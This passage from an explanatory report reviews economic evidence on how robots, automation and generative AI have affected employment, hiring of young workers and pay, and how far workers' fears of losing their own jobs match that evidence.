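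Few existing factory workers lost their jobs. Factories mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. More young people in exposed areas also went to university rather than into vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think these young people may even have gained in the long run. Existing workers tended to stay at their plants longer than they otherwise would have. Many moved to new tasks for the same employer, in occupations that paid better and involved less routine work.

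Dauth and colleagues found that robots hardly changed the average earnings of the manufacturing workers they followed. Workers who stayed at their plant earned more, but those who had to change plants or leave manufacturing lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it. Robots therefore widened the earnings gap between workers who had seemed similar beforehand.

The 2018 presentation listed falling wages among its results, which seems to conflict with these earnings records. But comparing average pay across places can mislead, because automation changes who has a job. If a factory stops hiring low-paid twenty-year-olds, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Following the same people over time avoids this problem.

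### Why the estimates disagree

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other changes, they looked at which tasks were common in each industry before robots were widespread, since robots would later suit some tasks better than others. They estimate that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or roughly 5% over 14 years.

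*Robots at work* reports that robots did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Graetz and Michaels also found that wages rose. Researchers have since shown survey respondents the finding on total employment to see whether it reassures them.

| | United States | Germany | 17 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
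| Comparison | Local areas, 1990–2007 | Local areas, 1994–2014 | Industries, 1993–2007 |
| Total employment | About 6 fewer jobs per robot locally, 3.3 nationally | No clear change | No significant fall |
| Pay, per extra robot per thousand workers | −0.77% locally, −0.42% nationally | Average earnings of factory workers hardly changed | Not measured this way; wages rose in the early version |
| Who lost | Manual factory workers and local service workers | Young people seeking factory jobs, and workers forced out | Low-skilled workers |

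The studies disagree partly because their methods detect different effects. When a car plant's workers have less to spend, the local barber loses customers. A comparison of areas includes that loss, but a comparison of industries does not count it against the car industry. The loss may even make the car industry look better by comparison, since it lowers employment in an industry without robots.

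The American and German studies compare local areas in nearly the same way, so their method cannot explain the difference between their results. The choice of years explains some of it. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the American figures to 2014, the estimated loss of employment shrank by about 40%, perhaps because wages had fallen further and some of the jobs had returned. The smaller loss is still well above the German estimate.

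Labour law and unions probably explain more. Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced about half as many factory workers in Germany as in the United States, mostly in areas with weak unions. Dismissing workers is also expensive in Germany, so firms have a reason to retrain them. Workers who keep their jobs keep spending in local shops, so German towns may have mostly avoided the second round of losses that American towns suffered. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two countries can't prove it because they differ in many other ways.

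Both local studies found that robots reduced factory employment, but they differ on whether enough other work appeared nearby to make up for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no growth in other American occupations, even among people with master's degrees or doctorates.

### A count of 127 studies

Economists have published many more estimates like these. In *Technology and jobs*, Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2023) reviewed 127 studies, published between 1988 and early 2021, of technology and employment in industrialised countries since the 1980s. Their search began with 8,748 records, most of them irrelevant.

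Hötte and colleagues sorted the findings by three effects. Replacement is another name for the displacement effect. Reinstatement means any new jobs linked to the technology, including jobs making and maintaining the machines. The real income effect is close to the productivity effect. In a 2022 version of the review, they report that 69 of the 103 studies that looked for replacement found it, compared with 64 of 79 for reinstatement and 23 of 33 for the real income effect.

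Fewer studies estimated the net effect on total employment. Of their results, 26 showed a gain, 16 showed a loss, 31 depended on factors such as the type of worker, and 16 were weak or inconclusive. The balance of gains and losses also varied with the measure of technology. Some studies use several measures, so they appear more than once in the table.

| Measure of technology | Net gain | Net loss | Mixed or weak |
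|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Robots | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| New products and processes | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Productivity | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Other measures, such as patents and automation risk | 8 | 6 | 15 |

New products tend to create jobs because they give customers something else to buy. New production processes have less certain effects on employment, since they are usually meant to make the same thing with fewer inputs. Computers have mostly benefited skilled workers and service workers, so a typist could be worse off even if there were a net gain in jobs.

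The productivity studies have the worst balance of findings, which is a problem for the reassuring view because productivity is the broadest of these measures. But Hötte and colleagues point out that rising productivity has historically gone with shorter working weeks, which people may welcome.

These are counts of studies, so they are a poor measure of the number of jobs. A study that finds a thousand jobs created counts the same as one that finds a million destroyed. The standards of evidence were also lenient. A study counted in favour of reinstatement if demand rose for even one group of workers, and a finding of higher productivity was enough to count in favour of the real income effect. Only 9% of the studies of that effect examined prices, so few could show whether customers shared the savings.

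Hötte and colleagues conclude that anxieties about widespread technological unemployment "lack an empirical base". That is fair for total employment in rich countries from the 1980s until about 2020, but with 26 results showing gains, 16 showing losses and 47 in between, the evidence for a net gain is weaker than people sometimes assume. Workers could still have had reason to worry about themselves, since the same review finds that technology harmed blue-collar workers. The review's search ended more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so none of the results concern the language models that office workers now worry about.

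### Why firms that automate often grow

Companies that automate frequently hire, as business leaders often point out in response to such worries. But they can do so even when automation reduces employment in their industry as a whole.

Two hypothetical furniture makers each sell 1,000 tables a month and employ 100 people. The first buys machines that reduce the labour needed per table by a fifth. It cuts its price, sells 1,500 tables and now needs 120 workers. Many of its new customers used to buy from the second firm, whose sales fall to 600 tables and workforce to 60. Together, the two firms now sell 5% more tables but employ 180 people instead of 200.

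A researcher who compared the two firms would see the automating one grow by 20% and the other shrink by 40%. This difference would not show that automation creates jobs, because the automating firm took customers from the other, and neither could have taken so many if both had bought the machines. The second firm's workers did suffer because their employer was slow to invest.

Firms that automate may already have been growing. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster in employment and revenue than firms that did not, but their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Growing firms have more money to spend on machines and more reason to buy them, so their hiring is poor evidence that the machines created the jobs.

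New technology at one firm does not always reduce employment at its competitors. The review by Hötte and colleagues describes research by Fung on American banks between 1992 and 2002, which found that banks using more technology hired more staff. When a bank patented a new process, demand for labour rose at other banks too, perhaps because they could learn from the innovation.

The review also describes Faber's finding that robots in American industries reduced employment in parts of Mexico that relied on exports to the United States. Those regions had competed by offering cheap labour, an advantage that shrank once robots could do the work. Studies of American firms or towns would not count the lost Mexican jobs.

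According to the review, Autor and Salomons found that when an industry becomes more productive, people work fewer hours in it, but employment rises in the industries that buy from it. More productive steelmaking, for example, may remove jobs at the steelworks but create some at a bicycle maker by making steel cheaper. As with the furniture makers, whether automation appears to create jobs depends on how much of the economy the researcher includes.

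### People whose employers automated

Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual workers in a single occupation, the telephone operators. Dutch records cover a much wider range of work.

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What happens to workers at firms that automate*, linked Dutch firms' spending on automation to their employees' earnings. The data cover all private industries except finance from 2000 to 2016. Firms tend to buy automation in bursts, with little spending in between, so the researchers could date each burst and compare workers' earnings and employment before and after it.

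Workers already at a firm when it automated became more likely to leave. Over the next five years, these workers lost an average total of 9% of one year's earnings, or a little over a month's pay, because of days without work. *Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found little change in wage rates.

The estimated loss is fairly stable, ranging from 8% to 11% across different versions of the analysis. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2019) also found that benefits replaced only part of this loss, even though the Netherlands has a generous welfare system by international standards.

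The average loss of a month's pay over five years may understate what workers have to fear, because it covers all incumbents, including those who stayed and lost nothing. In a hypothetical case where automation pushed out one worker in ten and had no effect on the others, each person pushed out would have lost 90% of a year's earnings. A small loss for everybody would produce the same average.

Older workers, those with a mid-level education and employees of smaller firms lost the most. The early version also found larger losses among longer-serving workers. Their skills may have been useful mainly to that employer, while small firms probably have fewer other tasks to offer affected workers. The older telephone operators also had trouble finding other work.

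Bessen and colleagues found that the effects of automation were more gradual than those of mass layoffs, and that it displaced far fewer workers, both at each firm and across the workforce. Most Dutch workers who lost their jobs in those years therefore lost them for other reasons.

Bessen and colleagues found no such losses after firms invested in computers. In the American study of robots, exposure to computer equipment likewise did not reduce local employment and may have raised it. Many computers help people with their tasks, whereas spending on automation is meant to replace labour. But comparing the years just before and after a purchase can miss slow changes, such as the long decline in the number of American accounting clerks.

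The Dutch figures also leave out some people whom automation harmed. In the invented furniture industry, the 40 people who lost their jobs worked for the firm that bought no machines. A study of workers at automating firms would not count them as displaced, and might use them as a comparison group.

#### Young Germans and older Dutch workers

The German and Dutch studies found losses in different groups, but their results are compatible. In Germany, young people lost access to factory jobs while the average incumbent worker lost almost nothing. In the Netherlands, older incumbents lost the most. The Dutch earnings figures follow people who already had a job at the firm, so they don't capture losses to people the firm never hired.

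Results for incumbent workers may differ between the two countries because the Dutch data cover all kinds of automation in large and small firms, while German robots are mostly in large manufacturing industries, where unions are strong and plants have other work to offer. Even in Germany, workers who had to leave their plant did badly. How incumbents fare depends a great deal on whether their employer has other work for them.

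Workers also fare worse after losing a job if their old tasks are in less demand elsewhere. A review by Hötte and colleagues cites research by Blien and colleagues, which found that people in highly routine jobs lost income after a layoff, and that routine work predicted these losses better in recent periods than in the 1980s. The review also cites several studies in which people from occupations at high risk of automation were unemployed for longer. A welder whose plant closes can look for welding work at another plant, but if a robot replaced the welder, other plants may have made the same change.

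### A hundred jobs lost and a hundred created

Total employment can stay the same while the people in an exposed occupation expect to lose heavily. In an invented example, a town has 100 invoice clerks who earn £30,000 a year. Software takes over all their tasks, and all 100 jobs disappear. In the same year, local employers create 100 new jobs that pay £36,000.

Thirty of the new jobs go to the clerks, 50 to shop workers who had been earning £22,000, and the last 20 to graduates who had not worked before. Fifty of the other clerks then take the jobs the shop workers left, and the remaining 20 find no work.

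| Former clerks | Change in each one's yearly pay | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in new jobs | +£6,000 | +£180,000 |
| 50 in shops | −£8,000 | −£400,000 |
| 20 without work | −£30,000 | −£600,000 |
| All 100 | −£8,200 on average | −£820,000 |

The town had 150 people in these jobs before the software arrived and has 150 now. Total pay has risen from £4.1 million to £4.7 million. An economist who studied only these totals would report, using accurate figures, that automation eliminated no jobs and raised wages by about 15%.

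A clerk who could not tell which group she would join faced an expected loss of £8,200 a year, or 27% of her pay. She had a 70% chance of ending up worse off and a 20% chance of losing her whole wage. If the other clerks' prospects stayed the same, about 71 of the 100 would have to get new jobs before the group as a whole came out ahead, and 29 would still be worse off.

Suppose the software has not arrived and the clerk thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will. Her expected loss is a quarter of £8,200, or £2,050 a year, which is about 7% of her pay. She can reasonably fear this risk more than a certain loss of £2,050 a year. People insure their houses, although most houses never burn down, because a small chance of ruin matters more to them than the premium. A clerk usually can't insure against her skills losing their value, and she may have taken out a mortgage assuming they would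 keep it.

Evidence that automation has not reduced total employment does not contradict a worker's fear of losing her own job. It might calm her if she had assumed there would be no work for anyone, since it is better to be unemployed in a town with new jobs than in one without them. But her risk depends mainly on who gets those jobs. If automation displaced 100 clerks, total employment would be the same whether all of them got the new jobs or none did.

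The example is deliberately harsh, because the software takes over every task and the employer has no other work for the clerks. In the Dutch records, incumbent workers' losses averaged less than 2% of a year's pay in each of the five years, compared with 27% for the clerks. Most people whose employer automates should therefore expect a much smaller loss than the clerks'. The clerks' fear is more reasonable for someone whose job consists almost entirely of exposed tasks, who works for a small firm, or who is too old to start again easily.

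## Employment data since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since looked for its effects in payrolls, government surveys and online CVs. They have found no general loss of jobs. Young people seem to be finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but economists disagree about how much AI has to do with it.

### The 19% gap among young Americans

The most quoted evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure ratings and divided them into five groups.

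Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. This growth is hard to reconcile with mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10% in the other three.

The 19% figure combines these two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%. By the same calculation, it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable shortfall. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

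About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and some people may count towards it twice. If a graduate who would once have gone into customer service becomes a care assistant instead, exposed employment is one lower and less exposed employment is one higher. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms fell by only 2%.

The 19% is also not a count of people who lost their jobs. Anyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out, and many of them had not yet started work.

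### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

An employer can shrink its young workforce without dismissing anyone, because young workers get older. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year about 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 leave, so the firm must hire 40 to keep the group at 100. If it hires only 34, the group shrinks to 94 within a year.

Something like this seems to have happened in the ADP sample. Since 2022 employers have hired fewer people at every age, and fewer workers have quit or lost their jobs. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in unexposed ones, so they cannot explain the gap. The gap opened because hiring of young workers fell further in exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

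Swedish employers also adjusted mainly by hiring less, according to the economics site ProMarket. For workers aged 22 to 25, the change in departures was about a quarter as large as the fall in hires. Swedish law limits dismissals through a last-in, first-out rule, so employers have reason to cut hiring first, whatever is causing them to cut back. But American employers, who can dismiss people more easily, also adjusted mainly by hiring less.

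When German factories with robots hired fewer young people, most of those they didn't hire took their first jobs in services or went to university instead. Nobody has yet followed young Americans long enough to see whether they will do as well.

### Handing over a task or working on it with AI

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues also checked whether the way people use AI makes a difference to employment. Anthropic's records separate tasks that people hand over to Claude (automated use) from tasks they do with its help (complementary use). The economists compared occupations on both kinds of use and on total use at the same time.

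In occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers in their forties.

This could be because language models are better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, than tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, and interest rates or remote work alone do not easily explain it.

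The finding is a correlation between what people ask one company's chatbot to do and employment across whole occupations. People may delegate routine tasks most readily, and employers may have been cutting entry-level jobs in routine occupations for older reasons, such as moving the work abroad.

### Education, the pandemic and the choice of firms

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their research, leaves open whether AI caused the gap: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

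The gap remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and after adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or its suitability for remote work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it much more. Among firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, or by 9 points after this adjustment. In the sample that begins in 2021, the adjusted gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

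This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the graduate share may partly measure exposure to AI, since language models are good at what people learn in formal courses. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They treat the two estimates as a range. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which favours an AI explanation.

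By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because people could do much of this work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and ended around the time ChatGPT came out in 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations well below their earlier relative position, so a return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain them.

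The choice of firms also affects the results. ADP's sample has a higher share of large employers and exposed jobs than the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Some young people may also have found jobs at small firms that the ADP sample misses.

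The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the American economy as a whole. The evidence that young people are losing ground in white-collar industries is stronger because it appears in both sources.

### The same gap in earlier recessions

Employers in these industries may always cut young recruits first when business is bad. Meng and Chen (2026) tested this in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* by applying the recent exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before such language models existed. They used government records of employment by age and industry in 21 states. The table converts their results to percentages.

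| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra shortfall for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

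The last row shows the change in employment specific to young workers in exposed industries, after removing changes that affected young workers or exposed industries in general. In the recent period, young employment went from 100 to 87 in exposed industries and from 100 to 109 in other industries, so the exposed group ended about 20% behind. Employment of older workers in exposed industries ended about 5% behind that of older workers elsewhere. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.84, a 16% shortfall specific to the young.

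The shortfall among young workers in these industries was about the same in both earlier recessions, long before AI, so a gap of this size is not in itself evidence that AI caused it.

But the United States was not in a recession between 2023 and 2025. Meng and Chen examined 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–09 recession, and found that young workers in exposed industries usually gained slightly and very rarely fell behind by more than 8%. The older workers' record is also unusual, because they too lost jobs in exposed industries in the earlier recessions, but this time their numbers held steady.

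So something unusual has probably happened to young workers, though AI may not be the cause. Meng and Chen also reassigned the exposure ratings at random among industries within the same broad sector, and about 12% of these reassignments produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The gap could therefore reflect a slump in whole sectors that happen to be exposed, such as information or finance.

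Meng and Chen also used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, up to September 2026. It shows no clear gap between November 2022 and June 2025, but the survey is so small that it could easily have missed a gap of less than about 11%. From July 2025 to September 2026, young workers in the most exposed occupations were about 12% behind on a similar comparison. Their number had hardly changed, while employment had grown among other young workers and among older workers in the same occupations. This result is fragile, because the gap shrinks to about 2% and could be zero when Meng and Chen give equal weight to each combination of occupation and state.

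### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations or industries mixes the effects of AI with those of other changes. Researchers can better separate them by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9% relative to those firms within six quarters, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment at adopters continued on its earlier trend.

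The decline began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. They cannot test this with their data, and they note that the fall may prove temporary if employers expected too much.

Managers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more so for entry-level than for experienced staff. They were more reluctant to use AI instead of a junior recruit when the tasks were complex.

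#### Copilot and the timing of contracts

Firms that adopted AI may have cut junior hiring for unrelated reasons. Raymond and Dillon (2026) made the best attempt to deal with this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions about it, at 5,414 large firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

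Programmers at large firms cannot install a tool like GitHub Copilot until lawyers, security staff and buyers approve it. They already met regularly to review the firm's existing contract with GitHub, on dates set before Copilot existed. Some firms could therefore buy Copilot earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

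The reviewed firms hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. Only a minority of them bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29%, or about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. Most of the fall was among junior software engineers, whose hiring dropped by roughly 40%. Firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before, but chose people with more experience and higher degrees. The number of people leaving did not rise.

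The estimate assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot. It could be wrong if firms also used those reviews to buy other labour-saving software or cut budgets. But reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot was available, or on the hiring of other professionals such as accountants, which makes a general budget cut unlikely.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI tool reduced entry-level hiring, but it covers only one occupation. The lost hires come to less than 0.2% of the firms' workforce each quarter, and the total number of technical staff did not change in the first year. Smaller firms may have hired some of the people these firms turned away.

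Raymond and Dillon's data help explain why other studies disagree. Early adopters were already hiring faster before Copilot came out, so a simple comparison with other firms can make AI seem to increase hiring. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of their workforce between January 2022 and December 2024. Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can therefore make AI seem responsible for a slump that also occurred at firms without it. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to such wider conditions.

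#### Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no such effect in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and employment up to December 2024.

Early-career workers in Denmark have also lost employment share in several of these occupations. Their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, from around 8%. It did not fall further at workplaces that encourage people to use chatbots, as would be expected if chatbots were the cause. The margin of error allows for an extra fall of at most a third of a percentage point there.

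About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots. Even if all of them had seen that largest possible fall of 0.33 points, adoption would explain only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the national decline, less than a quarter of it. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore conclude that adopting firms are not driving the decline, and that the wider economy or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may be responsible.

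This is good evidence against the idea that Danish firms bought chatbots and then stopped recruiting juniors. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, because they could do so before encouraging anyone to use it. In the comparison workplaces, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had used one at work anyway, which would make any effect harder to detect.

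A third of a percentage point is about 4% of the early-career share, so the Danish result seems incompatible with the 9% fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found in the United States. This may be partly because the two studies define adoption differently. A firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its work has adopted it more fully than one that tells its staff to try a chatbot. The Copilot result is easier to reconcile with the Danish one, because the Danish estimates for software developers alone are too imprecise to contradict it.

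### New tasks and little change in pay

About 8% of Danish workers who used chatbots said the tools had already given them entirely new tasks. The share was about 17% where employers promoted the tools. The most common new tasks involved fitting AI into how the workplace operates, such as writing rules for its use. Others included drafting material with AI and checking its output.

These tasks may be early signs of the reinstatement effect, but most went to people who already had jobs, and some are burdens that AI created. Teachers reported having to detect homework written by a chatbot, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had added to their work.

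American employers are also rewriting jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to rate the AI exposure of tasks in 9.4 million job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The average exposure of advertised jobs fell during 2023 and later partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising a smaller proportion of exposed jobs, 39.5% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from the two together. An exposed task that disappears from an advertisement may have gone to AI or to a senior colleague.

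Pay has changed less than hiring. In Denmark, chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar people who did not use them, but the gap was about as large before chatbots existed. Once Humlum and Vestergaard allowed for this, they found no change in earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used a chatbot every day or said it saved them more than an hour a day.

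Danes who used chatbots were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. Chatbots may help people into better work by giving them expertise they lack, but people often change occupation to earn more, with or without a chatbot.

In the American payroll data, base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, but it excludes the bonuses and shares that matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Meng and Chen estimate that young people who found steady jobs in exposed industries earned about 3% less than expected from the comparison groups, but the true difference could be zero.

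Employers rarely cut current workers' pay, so stable pay is weak evidence that demand for their work has not fallen. According to Autor and Thompson's theory, pay may also stay stable if AI takes some of an occupation's easy tasks and some of its hard ones, because the effects on pay may cancel out.

### What employed Americans report

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026, which he describes in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI. In response to another question, 9% credited AI with a promotion.

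The poll understates losses because everyone in it had a job. Suppose 6 out of every 100 workers lost their jobs to AI, and 3 of them have since found other jobs while 3 are still looking. A poll of employed people could reach only 97 of the 100, and 3 of those would report a loss, so the estimate would be about 3%, half the true figure. The longer people stay out of work, the more of them such a poll misses. It also misses people who retired early after a layoff, and graduates who never found work and so have no lost job to report.

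People who took a job created by AI are much more likely to be in the sample than people who lost one to AI, since most of those who took a job are presumably still employed. The poll therefore can't show that AI has created twice as many jobs as it has destroyed.

The 6% also looks too high. It would amount to nearly ten million Americans, while LinkedIn counted 1.3 million new AI-related roles worldwide over two years. Many respondents were probably thinking of familiar jobs that now involve AI. The figure for losses may contain similar mistakes, because workers often cannot tell whether AI caused a layoff.

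### Better AI than in most of the data

Most of these studies cover years when AI was much less capable than it is now. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

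The Danish records end in December 2024, and the studies of Copilot and job advertisements end in June 2025. At that time, Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. The Danish results are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on pay or employment, but readers can infer little from them about agents that can finish whole projects.

The weakness of early models also makes it less likely that AI directly caused the early fall in junior hiring. If the best agent failed at 97.5% of freelance projects in late 2025, its predecessors cannot have taken over many whole jobs in early 2023. They could still have saved enough time on small tasks for firms to need fewer recruits, as seems to have happened with Copilot. But employers' expectations and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of the first year's decline.

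The payroll gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, far more slowly than the models' abilities. This is only mildly reassuring, because employers need time to reorganise work around a new tool, and people still have to check the work of an agent that fails at more than half of its projects. The newest employment figures in these studies are from September 2026, two months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

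## Surveys of whether fear follows a worker's own exposure

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only a minority worry about their own. Fear for one's own job follows exposure more closely than fear for jobs in general does, so polls can give quite different results about who is afraid, depending on which fear they measure.

### Everyone's jobs and one's own

The Philadelphia Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, surveyed 2,632 employed Americans between December 2025 and January 2026. About 63% agreed that AI "is affecting the job market overall", and 13% disagreed. Only 27% agreed that it "is affecting my personal job and career opportunities", and 47% disagreed.

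Agreeing with these statements doesn't necessarily mean fearing AI, since AI can also affect a career for the better. That may be why executives were more likely than most employees to agree with the second one. The answers are still useful for comparing industries. In information, professional and business services, where exposure is high, the share who saw an effect on their own job was 7 points larger than the share who did not. In construction, where exposure is low, it was 41 points smaller. The two industries are 48 points apart on workers' own jobs, but only 19 points apart on the job market as a whole.

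Other polls mostly ask about either jobs in general or workers' own jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) and Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) cover jobs in general. Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) describes a poll in which 51,993 Americans marked which of 20 possible harms from AI worried them. Gallup's polls, reported in Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) and by Fortune (2026), ask workers about their own jobs, as does Pew's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025).

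| Poll | Belief or worry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | 71% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | AI will cause widespread job losses within ten years | 68% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | At least somewhat worried about job loss from AI | 64% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2024 | AI will mean fewer job opportunities for me in the long run | About a third |
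| Saad, 2026 | Worried that technology could make my job obsolete | 27% |
| Fortune, on Gallup's early 2026 poll | Very or somewhat likely that I will lose my current job to technology | 18% |

Some of the difference comes from the time span. A 60-year-old can expect there to be fewer jobs in 20 years without fearing for her own, because she will have retired by then.

More workers fear for their own jobs, and more adults expect there to be fewer jobs overall. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* puts the share of workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete at 13% to 17% between 2017 and 2021, and at 22% in 2023. That share was about 20% in 2025 and is now 27%. The share of adults who expect fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. According to Pew Research Center, it rose fastest among people under 30, from 61% to 73%.

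### A one-in-five chance of losing the job

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on people's fear of losing their own jobs in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 Americans, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI at work, in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The main question asks for the probability, from 0 to 100%, "that you will lose your job due to generative AI" within two years.

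The average answer was 20%. People who used AI at work put the risk at 25%, and others put it at 18%. These averages come from only some of the survey's respondents. The first wave did not include the question, and the next four included it only for people who used AI at work. Only the March 2026 wave included non-users, and it left out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. The survey therefore can't show whether non-users' fear has grown.

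Few people hold the average view. Among those who did not use AI at work, the average estimate of the risk was 18%, but 53% put it below 5%. If these people averaged 2%, the other 47% must have averaged about 36%. Some of the high answers may be guesses, because people sometimes say 50% when they have no idea.

Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with a New York Fed survey from 2024, in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% over one year. The actual rate was about 16%. They write that fear of AI rivals the total risk workers perceive, but the 20% covers two years, and a 13% risk each year comes to about 24% over that period. AI alone would then account for four-fifths of the usual total, which is hard to believe. In the poll that Fortune published, only about 3% of employed Americans said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, although that poll missed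 people who were still out of work. Workers may have overestimated the risk from AI because the question named it.

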